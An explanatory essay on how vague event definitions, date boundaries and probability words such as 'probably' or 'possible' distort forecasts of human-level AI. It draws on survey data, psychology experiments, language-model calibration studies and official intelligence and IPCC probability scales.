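# How Vague Wording Distorts Forecasts of Human-Level AI

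## The parts of a forecast of human-level AI

"AI will probably surpass human intelligence by 2030" is a forecast of human-level AI, a statement about when machines will match or outdo people at thinking. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, last updated January 2024), a page by the research group AI Impacts, lists twenty surveys on the question, the earliest from 1972. Most respondents worked in AI or close to it. Today the heads of AI companies also make these forecasts in interviews, and newspapers report them.

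A forecast has four parts: an event, a date, a probability and the person whose belief it is. "AI will probably surpass human intelligence by 2030" includes the first three but leaves out the person. Readers have to fill in whatever a forecast leaves open, and two readers can fill it in differently without noticing.

### What each part leaves open

The event is the most loosely worded part of a forecast. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", as TechRound quoted him. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, paraphrased this as AI surpassing human intelligence by the end of 2025. Seventeen months later, Storyboard18's *Elon Musk predicts AI could surpass human intelligence by 2030* (2025) used nearly the same phrase in its headline, but the 2030 date was for a much bigger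 event, AI that outthinks all of humanity combined. Musk now gave 2026 for AI that outdoes any single person. Someone who saw only the two headline dates would conclude that he had pushed his forecast back five years, but his forecast for the same event had slipped by only about one. By September 2026 he was forecasting a third event, AI that outperforms people in every field, by the end of 2027 or 2028, according to Mehta (2026) in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*.

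The date in a forecast is mostly precise, but "by 2030" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested both when he spoke of "the end of this decade, by 2030". The one-year difference matters a good deal when 2030 is three or four years off, though it would hardly matter for a date half a century away. It is also unclear whether the date is when the machine first exists or when the public learns of it. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, said in an interview that he could not quite rule out that the event he forecasts had already happened "behind closed doors", though he thought it unlikely (80,000 Hours, 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*).

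"Probably" is a verbal likelihood, a word or phrase that stands in for a probability. It suggests more than an even chance, but readers differ on how much more. Reporters often swap one such word for another. The headline of Ingham (2026), *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, uses "will", while the article's summary uses "may". Other forecasts contain no likelihood. In a 2007 survey that AI Impacts lists under the name Klein, 888 people answered the question "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?", and the median answer fell between 2030 and 2050. AI Impacts finds it unclear how people read such a question. They may have named the year by which they thought the event was as likely as not, or the year by which they were fairly sure it would happen.

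A forecast also includes the person whose belief it is. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, credits Altman with something very close to the sentence at the top of this section. But Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if 2030 came without "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". Read literally, that is a much lower bar, since a pocket calculator already does sums that no person can do. The belief credited to Altman therefore comes partly from the headline writer.

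In a survey, the forecaster is a group of people, and the forecast depends on who is in it. AI Impacts records a 2017 survey by Walsh in which AI experts gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, while non-experts gave it the same chance of arriving by 2039. AI Impacts also warns about researchers who work directly on building general AI, because optimists are more likely to enter that field and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

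The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes a forecast with all four parts. It gives the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median date, the date by which he puts the chance at 50%, for a milestone called the Automated Coder. This is the point at which a company building artificial general intelligence (AGI, a common name for human-level AI with no agreed definition) would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. His median was mid-2028. Three months earlier it had been late 2029, and the project has shortened its forecasts again since. A forecast therefore also needs to include the date on which the person held the belief.

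### Vague, ambiguous and uncertain

These gaps are of different kinds and need different remedies. A term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, a definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports as widely agreed. For example, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says there is no absolute answer to whether a man of 180 cm is tall. Measuring him again won't help. A term is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings, as "bat" does for the animal and the thing used to hit a ball. Uncertainty about the world is different from both. Everyone knows what "it will rain here tomorrow" means, but not whether it will. *A taxonomy and treatment of uncertainty for ecology and conservation biology* (Regan, Colyvan and Burgman, 2002) also distinguishes uncertainty in language from uncertainty about determinate facts, which it calls epistemic.

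The sentence about 2030 contains all three. "Surpass human intelligence" is ambiguous between outdoing any one person and outdoing everyone put together, and asking the speaker would settle which is meant. Even if the speaker means any one person, the phrase is still vague in more than one way, because "intelligence" leaves open which abilities count and how to weigh them against each other. Ord describes a possible system with more raw intelligence than any human that would still be applying for entry-level jobs, since it would lack experience, relationships and knowledge of how a particular firm works. Further testing could not settle whether that system has surpassed human intelligence, because the answer depends on where someone decides to draw the line.

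The line between vagueness and ambiguity is slightly blurred. The Open Encyclopedia treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the possible precise readings are close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm") instead of far apart like the two meanings of "bat". The important difference for forecasts is that a speaker can clear up an ambiguity by saying which meaning she intended, but may have no precise threshold to report for a vague term.

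Vague words still carry information. Someone who learns that Safia is tall can't rule out any particular height but should think greater heights more likely, and "probably by 2030" shifts a reader's expectations in much the same way. Ord makes a related defence of "AGI" in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, comparing it to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers planning a route from the valley can sensibly talk about being inside the cloud, and pack ropes for it, even though there is no exact step at which they enter it. The word is least useful once they are in the haze at the edge, arguing about whether they are inside. By that comparison, vagueness did little harm to a forecast made in 1972 but does more to one made in 2026, when the period in which it is unclear whether AGI has arrived may be as long as the time left before the forecast date.

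If the wording were perfect, the only uncertainty left in a forecast would be about the world, such as how fast AI will improve. The forecast would express that uncertainty in numbers.

### A forecast of timing is a curve

Those numbers form a curve. The invented percentages below show one imaginary forecaster's beliefs about two events. The wording of both events comes from real survey questions listed by AI Impacts.

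| By the end of | AI can do most professions at least as well as a typical person | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 35% | 10% |
| 2030 | 60% | 24% |
| 2035 | 80% | 50% |
| 2045 | 90% | 72% |
| 2070 | 97% | 90% |

The curve is cumulative, meaning that each figure is the chance that the event has happened by that date, so the figures in a column can never fall over time. The chance that the event arrives within a given period is the difference between two rows. For the right-hand event, the chance of arrival in 2031 to 2035 is 50 − 24 = 26%. A percentile year is the date beside that percentage in the column. The right-hand event has a 10% year of 2028, a 50% year (the median year) of 2035 and a 90% year of 2070. The remaining 10% covers all later dates and the possibility that the event never happens. Forecasters call the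 span from the 10% year to the 90% year an 80% interval, here 2028 to 2070. It is often more informative than the median because it shows how unsure the forecaster is.

Whether this forecaster believes that AI will probably surpass human intelligence by 2030 depends on how those words are read, even though her beliefs about the world stay the same. If "surpass human intelligence" means the right-hand event, she doesn't believe it, since she gives that event 24%. If it means the left-hand event and "by 2030" includes all of 2030, she does, at 60%. If "by 2030" stops at the end of 2029, her probability for the left-hand event is about 47% (spreading the chance evenly over 2029 and 2030), so she doesn't.

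Real curves can be far wider than this one. For the 2023 survey of 1,714 AI researchers, AI Impacts gives a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027, a 50% chance by 2047 and a 90% chance by 2186. The survey defined HLMI with the right-hand wording in the table. Quoting only 2047 leaves out the 10% chance that HLMI arrives by 2027 and the 10% chance that it arrives after 2186.

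### Why rain and elections are easier

Loose wording causes less trouble in forecasts of rain and elections because a rain gauge or a vote count settles what happened. Human-level AI has no such measure, and in 2026 people already disagree about whether some version of it is here. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, reports that OpenAI suggested in September that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its Astra model. He adds that AI reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions, but still lacks essential faculties by others. According to The News International's *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026), in November Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang took the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the beginning of the change. Ord expects that even after AI has crossed the threshold, people may have trouble naming the year it did so.

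A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain every few days soon has a record that shows how often it rains when she says 70%. Human-level AI will arrive once or not at all, so forecasts of it can't be compared with earlier arrivals. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe their subject as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes", and forecasts of human-level AI have the same problems.

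Feedback on these forecasts can be very slow. In Michie's 1972 survey, 67 computer scientists estimated when there would be a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Fewer than a third expected it by 1992, almost another third chose 2022, and the rest expected it later. The median answer was fifty years, so it could not be confirmed until 2022. Given the spread of definitions that Musser describes, the people who chose 2022 were nearly right under some definitions, while under others the system they forecast does not yet exist.

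Finally, many people care about the answer, and most of them are not specialists. Musser traces how "AGI" went from a term in technical papers, and a label that united a small group of researchers in the 1990s, to a word that influences trillions of dollars of investment. A meteorologist's audience has grown up with weather forecasts, but most people who see a date for human-level AI see it in a headline, without the definition that came with it.

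### Words or substance

Two questions follow. How much of the disagreement about dates is really disagreement about words? And would better wording remove it?

Some famous disagreements about when human-level AI will arrive are smaller than they appear. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" was most likely to come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has given 2045, which Ord reports as his median year for the full automation of remote work. The two men were therefore dating different events, and Amodei's "most likely" need not be a median. The list of fourteen common errors that 80,000 Hours drew from its interview with Ord includes "Forecasting very different things while using the same words".

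Vague wording doesn't explain all the disagreement between forecasts. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra all answered the same question about the year in which AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Ord shows their curves side by side, and they overlap a lot but have very different medians. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes two Epoch researchers who reach substantially different conclusions from the same evidence because they weigh it differently, which is a disagreement about the world that no definition will settle.

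Morgan and Henrion, in a 1990 book on uncertainty, called linguistic imprecision "usually relatively easy to remove with a bit of clear thinking". Fourcultures' *Being Vague about Risk Assessment* contrasts this view with the work of the philosopher Mark Colyvan, who holds that domains full of vague terms need methods beyond ordinary probability. *'Operationalizable' questions*, a guide to writing questions that have definite answers, quotes the clairvoyance test of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and give a definite answer. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails, and so does a question about whether an AI will exhibit a goal that humans did not supply.

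The test is harder to pass than it looks, even for everyday events. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. Despite the specific price, deadline and product, it was still unclear how to settle the bet as the deadline approached, because people could argue over what counted as a restaurant and what counted as regularly selling. The bet eventually went to an arbiter.

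## How people turn probability words into numbers

Two readers who agree on what "surpass human intelligence" means could still read different probabilities into a forecast that AI will "probably" do so by 2030. Psychologists have measured the numbers people attach to such words since the 1960s, mostly with two kinds of experiment. In the simpler kind, people give one number for each probability word. In the other, they judge how well each of many numbers fits a word. Single numbers are quick to collect, and the big datasets consist of them. Judgements of fit take much longer, but they show the range of numbers a word can mean to one person.

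### One number per phrase

In *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, Lichtenstein and Newman (1967) asked 188 people what probability each of 41 words and phrases stood for. The average answer for "likely" was 72%, according to *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Many researchers have since repeated the exercise, usually with students.

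Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, pooled 21 studies of the numbers people assign to probability words, published between 1967 and 2018. The samples ranged from 11 to 683 people, with a median of 70, and only one study asked patients. For the 35 phrases that at least four studies had tested, the averages run fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite". The average for "impossible" is above zero because nobody can answer below zero, so every slip or misreading pushes it up.

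For 29 of the 35 phrases, results differed between studies by more than chance would explain, so a pooled average is a poor guide to how any particular audience will read a word. The average combines answers from nurses, auditors and psychology students, some of whom saw the word alone and others in a sentence about a disease or a job offer.

Two larger surveys went beyond students. In one of them, *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?*, Mauboussin and Mauboussin (2018) surveyed people outside the intelligence and scientific communities. Collins (2018), in *How likely is "likely"?*, puts their sample at 1,700. For "likely", 90% of the answers fell between 55% and 90%, and for "real possibility", between 20% and 80%. Even for "always", the range was 90% to 100%. Women tended to give higher numbers than men.

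The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski published a larger set in *CAPphrase* (2026), from an online quiz that 5,174 people took. Each person first compared pairs of phrases, saying which conveyed the higher probability, and then typed a number from 0 to 100 for each of 19 phrases in random order. The phrases had no event attached. Thimons (2026) calculated the averages and standard deviations for all the participants in *Tidy Tuesday*, including a few outlying answers that Kucharski drops from his own analysis. The table shows the results for seven of the phrases. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average.

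| Phrase | Average | Median | Range of the middle 80% of answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will happen | 98% | 100% | 91–100% | 7 |
| Likely | 73% | 75% | 60–85% | 10 |
| Probable | 71% | 75% | 60–85% | 12 |
| Realistic possibility | 57% | 60% | 25–80% | 21 |
| May happen | 42% | 40% | 20–60% | 17 |
| Could happen | 40% | 40% | 15–60% | 18 |
| Unlikely | 19% | 20% | 5–30% | 11 |

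The average for "likely" is within a point of the 1967 figure. That is reassuring, but the people who took the quiz are not a representative sample of newspaper readers. About four in five gave English as their first language, most of those who named a country lived in Britain or the United States, and all of them chose to take a quiz about probability words. The general public may well agree less about what the word means.

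The sentence about 2030 uses "probably", and the closest word Kucharski asked about was "probable". Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, found that phrases with "probable" meant the same numbers as phrases with "likely", so it is reasonable to take "probably" as about 70% to 75% for the average reader, with most readers somewhere between 60% and 85%. These figures are less exact than they look because people often round their answers. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski reports that more than half of the answers were multiples of 10, almost a third ended in 5, and one person in five rounded every answer.

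"Realistic possibility" had the widest spread of answers, with about double the standard deviation of "likely". British intelligence analysts use it officially for a 40–50% chance, but at least half of the people in the quiz put it at 60% or more, and a tenth put it at 25% or less. "May", "might" and "could" have nearly as wide a spread, which matters for news about AI because headlines use them so often.

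The quiz also gives a rough idea of how much the meaning changes when reporters swap one word for another, as Ingham's article on Musk did with "will" and "may". "Will happen" averaged 98% in the quiz and "may happen" 42%. Readers of the article may not have seen the two words as 56 points apart, since many people treat "will" in a headline as shorthand for somebody's opinion, but the two words can't both accurately describe what Musk believes.

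The quiz also left out "possible". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) takes its human figures from a synthesis of 20 studies by the statisticians Mosteller and Youtz, in which "possible" averages about 37%. Few people mean 37% by it. The answers cluster near zero and near 50%, presumably because some people hear "it can't be ruled out" and others hear "it could go either way". The average is therefore close to useless, and a forecaster who says that human-level AI is "possible" by 2030 has told the two groups quite different things.

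People interpret some probability words more consistently than others. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, a systematic review of medical research, identified five terms that laypeople and health professionals interpreted reliably. People also agree closely about words for the ends and the middle of the scale. In Kucharski's quiz, for example, "about even" had a standard deviation of under 4. But forecasts of human-level AI tend to use the words in between, where people agree less.

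### How well each number fits a word

A person who answers "70%" for "probably" would still accept the word at 69%. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) measured what the single number leaves out in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*. They used membership functions, which score how well each probability between 0 and 1 fits a word. The score is 0 if the word definitely does not cover that probability, 1 if it definitely does, and in between if it partly does.

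People find it hard to score directly how well a word describes a probability, so the experimenters had them compare pairs. Each participant saw a word such as "probable" and two spinners, discs on which the size of a coloured area showed a probability. She indicated which spinner the word described better and by how much. After many pairs, the experimenters calculated the scores that best reproduced her answers. They then showed her one spinner and two words and asked which word described it better. The scores from the first task predicted these choices well, which suggests that they reflect how she uses the words in general. Scores differed a great deal between participants but were stable for each one.

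Here are invented functions for two imaginary readers, Ana and Ben, for the word "probably".

| Probability | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit for Ana | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Fit for Ben | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

Ana's score of 0.8 at 60% means that she considers 60% a good but not perfect example of "probably". The scores are not probabilities and need not add up to 1.

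There are two obvious ways to get a single number out of a membership function. One is to take its peak, which gives 70% for Ana and 80% for Ben. The other is to average the probabilities, weighting each one by its fit:

average = sum of (probability × fit) ÷ sum of fits

Ana's weighted average is (50 × 0.2 + 60 × 0.8 + 70 × 1 + 80 × 0.6 + 90 × 0.2) ÷ 2.8, or about 69%, and Ben's is about 79%. The two methods give similar results here because both curves are fairly symmetrical. They could give very different results for a lopsided or flat curve, and then even the person whose curve it is may not be able to say which number they mean.

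Suppose the imaginary forecaster who gave AI a 60% chance of matching a typical person in most professions by the end of 2030 says that this will "probably" happen. Ana thinks 60% fits the word well, but Ben thinks it hardly fits, so he will assume the forecaster means something nearer 80%. If he later learns that she meant 60%, he may feel that she overstated the chance, though she used the word as Ana would.

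Other researchers have checked whether the results depend on the method, since a word's measured vagueness could come partly from how the experimenter asks. Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, compared results from the paired comparisons with direct ratings of how well each number fits. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz used a simpler test. For each of 18 phrases, they asked people for the best single number and the range of numbers they would accept. They also asked which phrases people would accept for each multiple of 5% from 5% to 95%. The three kinds of answer agreed closely.

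### Differences between people, and one person's own blur

Ana's and Ben's curves make it possible to separate two causes of differing answers that the spread in a survey such as Kucharski's doesn't distinguish. One is the vagueness of each person's own usage. Ana would happily use "probably" for anything from 60% to 80%, regardless of how other people use the word. The other is disagreement between people, which appears as the distance between her peak and Ben's.

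The meaning of probability words varies more between people than within one person. Dhami and Wallsten (2005), in *Interpersonal comparison of subjective probabilities*, cite a series of earlier studies in which people differed from one another by more than their own inconsistency could explain. Each person seems to have a fairly stable set of probability phrases, and two people's sets may have few phrases in common.

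People are not perfectly consistent with themselves. Kucharski showed everyone one pair of phrases at the start and again at the end with the order reversed, and some people contradicted their first answer. Some also said that one phrase conveyed a higher probability than another and then gave it a lower number. Much of this happens with phrases that are very close in meaning. People split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" is stronger, so an individual's choice between them may be little more than a guess.

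Stating a number removes the differences in how people interpret a probability word. It doesn't remove the forecaster's own uncertainty, because someone who isn't sure whether she believes 60% or 70% will still be unsure after picking one. But that uncertainty matters less. If the same number best matched "probably" for both the forecaster and the reader, the reader would get roughly the right idea even if each of them thought the word covered a wide range.

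Dhami and Wallsten also found that if two people each rank their own phrases from least to most probable, phrases at the same rank have similar meanings, even when the phrases themselves are different. Vogel and colleagues describe a study in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants put 23 expressions in much the same order, but the numbers they gave differed considerably.

This suggests a way to read AI forecasts, though none of these studies tested it on them. If a forecaster said last year that human-level AI by 2030 was "possible" and now says it is "likely", her probability has almost certainly risen, whatever numbers she attaches to those words. It is much less safe to conclude that two forecasters agree because both say "likely". Translating the "probably" in Musk's forecasts by Dhami and Wallsten's method would require knowing what other probability words he uses and how he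 ranks them, which a newspaper reader doesn't know.

Vogel and colleagues cite research showing that people are generally unaware of how much interpretations of probability words vary. Ben will not ask the forecaster what she meant by "probably" because he thinks he already knows.

### What changes the reading of the same word

The number people assign to a probability word depends on the event it describes, so quizzes that present the words alone miss an influence that is present in real forecasts. None of the experiments on this effect tested statements about AI, so everything below about human-level AI is inferred from research on other topics.

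People read the same probability word as a higher number when it describes something they already think is common. For example, "snow is likely in Oslo" suggests a higher number in January than in May. This is one of the better established effects of context. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox reported it in 1986, and Weber and Hilton found it again in 1990 with medical conditions.

Membership functions help explain why this might happen. Suppose that before Ana hears the word "probably", she already has some idea of what the speaker is likely to believe. If she thinks lower figures are more plausible, she might give 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Multiplying each weight by her fit score and averaging as before, she would conclude that the speaker means about 66%. If she expected an enthusiast and reversed the weights, she would get 73%, even though she understands the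 word the same way in both cases. The shift would be bigger with a vaguer word, because a flatter curve has less influence on the average.

For weather and illness, people have some experience of how often the event occurs. For human-level AI they have only their own beliefs, which vary widely. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype and someone who expects to lose her job to it next year could read "experts say AI will probably surpass human intelligence by 2030" and form different ideas of what the experts believe. This is separate from whether either reader agrees with the experts. A sceptic who understands that the experts mean 75% and thinks they are wrong has read the sentence correctly, but one who decides they can't mean more than 60% may have misread it.

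Weber and Hilton, and later Harris and Corner in 2011, found that people gave the same probability word a higher number when the outcome was worse. One explanation is politeness. A doctor who thinks a tumour is probably malignant may say "possibly" to soften the news, and a patient who knows that doctors do this will assume a higher probability. But Patt and Schrag argued in 2003 that people also expect those who warn of great dangers to exaggerate, and so assume a lower one. The direction of the effect therefore probably depends on what the listener thinks the speaker is trying to do.

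Readers of AI forecasts could easily make either adjustment. A reader who thinks company heads talk up their products will take a "probably" from Altman or Musk to mean a lower probability, while one who thinks researchers play down alarming opinions in public will take the same word from a researcher to mean a higher one.

**Negative wording.** In data spanning almost sixty years, people tend to place negative phrases further from 50% than their positive counterparts, so the numbers for pairs like "likely" and "unlikely" add up to less than 100%. In 1967, Lichtenstein and Newman found 79% for "quite likely" and 11% for "quite unlikely", which add up to 90%. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz also found this tendency. In the synthesis of 20 studies, "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%. In Kucharski's quiz they add up to about 92%, and "probable" and "improbable" to about 85%.

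"AI is unlikely to surpass human intelligence by 2030" and "AI will likely not surpass human intelligence by 2030" probably don't mean the same thing to readers. By the quiz figures, the first implies a 19% chance that it happens. The second implies 27%, if people subtract the figure for "likely" from 100. An editor who swapped one for the other would change the forecast by 8 percentage points, about as much as some forecasters change theirs in a year.

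Some researchers also claim that negative words are less precise, meaning that the numbers people give for them are more scattered, whatever their average. According to Petridis and colleagues, Smithson and colleagues documented this and Wintle and colleagues replicated it in a larger sample of the general population. The pattern barely appears in Kucharski's data, possibly because his participants saw the words without context. The standard deviation is 11 for "unlikely" and 10 for "likely", and the standard deviations for "improbable" and "probable" are about equal.

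**Directionality.** Some phrases point towards an event and others point away from it, even when they stand for similar numbers. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, give the example of a friend who says there is "some chance" he will come to your party, or that it is "doubtful". Both suggest a low probability, but you are more likely to buy extra food after "some chance". The direction becomes clearer if you add "because" to a forecast. People would naturally complete "There is a chance that AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030, because..." with reasons why it might, but would give reasons why it won't if the sentence began "It is unlikely that...". The psychologists Teigen and Brun suggested that most probability phrases have a direction distinct from the number. Following this suggestion, Budescu, Karelitz and Wallsten (2003),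 in *Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions*, tried to predict a phrase's direction from the shape of its membership function.

Collins and Mandel cite evidence that percentages, too, have a direction, and that even low ones tend to draw attention to the possibility that the event will happen, so "a 20% chance" sounds more encouraging than "unlikely". In their first experiment, 258 Canadians and Americans imagined that a financial adviser had told them a stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or that it had "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance" of doing so. They then learned what the stock did and rated the adviser.

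Earlier experiments by Jenkins, Harris and Lark found that forecasters seemed more credible when they used numbers. Collins and Mandel replicated this only for low-probability forecasts that turned out wrong because the stock rose. When a low-probability forecast turned out right, the adviser who had said "unlikely" seemed more credible. For high-probability forecasts, using words or numbers made no difference. In their second experiment, words communicated the implied advice (whether to buy the stock) more clearly than the probability, and numbers did the reverse. The results therefore did not support the general idea that people trust numbers more, but they did fit the idea that words carry a direction.

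For human-level AI, a phrase's direction probably matters most at low probabilities. The imaginary forecaster who gave HLMI a 24% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 could honestly say that it is "unlikely", that there is "a real chance" of it, or that the chance is "about 24%". But a reader who hears "unlikely" will probably conclude that there is nothing to prepare for, while one who hears "a real chance" may conclude that there is. A 24% chance of something this big could justify a lot of preparation, so "unlikely" could mislead a reader who is deciding what to do, even if the reader took it to mean roughly the right number.

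### How language models read the words

People increasingly get forecasts from summaries written by language models, which have to turn probability words into numbers or numbers into words. Researchers have therefore started running the experiments once done on people on the models.

Petridis and colleagues gave 11 expressions to 19 models, ten times each, and asked for a number from 0 to 100. The models put the words in the same order as people do, and agreed with people almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most other words, their numbers were somewhat higher than the human averages. The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and about 37 among people. The models' numbers may be further above people's for negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence for that was weak. The pattern was similar across most of the larger models,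 though even the newest ones tested, such as GPT-5.5, are already a generation old.

When a model consistently attaches higher probabilities to words like "unlikely" than people do, human readers will tend to assume a lower probability than the model means. The model will also tend to produce a percentage that is too high when it converts a human expert's "unlikely" into a number.

In another test, the researchers gave each model a random number, asked it for a word that described the number, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were an average of 4.5 points from the original numbers. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points, and four small models did worse than that. A large model can therefore turn a forecast into words and recover roughly the same number, as long as the same model does both steps. If a person reads the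 word instead, the number will again vary from reader to reader.

An older study, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), compared the numbers GPT-4 gave for 17 probability phrases with those from 123 people, most of them undergraduates, who had answered the University of Illinois' online survey *Perception of Probability Words*. GPT-4 differed from the people on 12 of the phrases. The medians were 15 points apart for "likely" and 10 points apart for "probable", but they matched for "highly likely", "almost certain" and "about even". Asking in Chinese instead of English moved GPT-4's figure for "highly likely" by 10 points.

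All these tests used words with little or no context. Petridis and colleagues report that Belem and colleagues (2024) attached such words to statements that the models treated as true or false, then asked how confident the speaker was. The models gave the same expression a higher number when they treated the statement as true. People do this too, but the effect was substantially larger in the models.

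This could be a problem when language models summarize AI forecasts. Suppose someone asks a model what probability an expert had in mind when she said that human-level AI would "probably" arrive by 2030. If Belem and colleagues' result carries over, the answer will depend partly on how likely the model itself rates that outcome. The model's estimate comes largely from training data that may be a year or more old, and many AI forecasts have changed a good deal in a year. The model might therefore interpret a new forecast as closer to an old consensus than the expert intended. Nobody has tested this on statements about AI, and newer models may be less prone to it.

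Duan and colleagues fitted a number to each hedge that GPT-4o used when answering science questions, choosing the numbers that best predicted whether its answers were correct. "Almost certain" got 0.68 and "very likely" got 0.36, while people's ratings of the same phrases average 0.92 and 0.85. The fitted numbers measure how reliable the model's answers were when it used each phrase, so they can't be compared directly with the numbers models give when asked what a word means. But they show that a model could define "very likely" much as people do and still use it for answers that were mostly wrong.

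Training can make language models hedge more faithfully. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled a model's answers to each question many times, measured how often they agreed, and trained the model to attach a hedge that matched the level of agreement. This greatly narrowed the gap between how confident the model sounded and how consistent its answers were. The researchers had to decide what each hedge meant, so they drew up a table, informed by the pooled averages of Vogel and colleagues, in which "possible" covers 40–55% and "likely" covers 55–70%. A model trained on that table would call a 60% chance "likely", but at least half of the people in Kucharski's quiz took the word to mean 75% or more.

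## Official scales that give probability words fixed ranges

People can attach different numbers to "probably", so several organisations have published a word scale, an official list that gives each probability word a range of percentages. The idea grew out of a misunderstanding at the CIA in 1951.

### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of whether the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade Yugoslavia. They concluded that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA board in charge of the estimate, what odds the board had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, whose staff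 had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

The disagreement within the board troubled Kent more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. The members had reviewed and approved the wording together, yet one thought an attack improbable and another thought it probable. It was the board's twenty-ninth estimate, and he wondered whether they had only seemed to agree on the earlier ones too. But when the agencies updated the estimate that May, they repeated the phrase.

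Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to draw up a fixed vocabulary. They first listed 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but the evidence behind most estimates was too rough to support such fine distinctions, and readers could not have inferred them from the words. So they started again from the numbers and kept only five bands: "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6 points), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5).

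Their strictest rule was that analysts should use "possible" only for events whose odds they could not estimate, and never with an adjective. "Serious possibility" broke this rule because "serious" suggests odds without committing the writer to any.

Some of Kent's colleagues pasted the chart on their office walls, and others laughed at it. Kent called his opponents "poets". They thought he was giving language a bogus precision. He conceded their argument that many readers are poets too, so an analyst who carefully chooses "probable" may still fail to convey 75%. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, in the same issue of the CIA's journal, reported a survey that found general agreement about "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other terms. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary. The CIA wrote in its introduction to a later reprint of Kent that his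 efforts to quantify such judgements "did not prevail".

### The scales in use now

The United States eventually adopted a scale, which is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Britain's scale, the probability yardstick, appears in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for British government analysts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the world's governments, has its own scale.

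| US Directive 203 | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: under 1% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: under 10% |
| Unlikely, or improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: under 33% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
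| Likely, or probable: 55–80% | Likely, or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: over 66% |
| Very likely, or highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: over 90% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain: over 99% |

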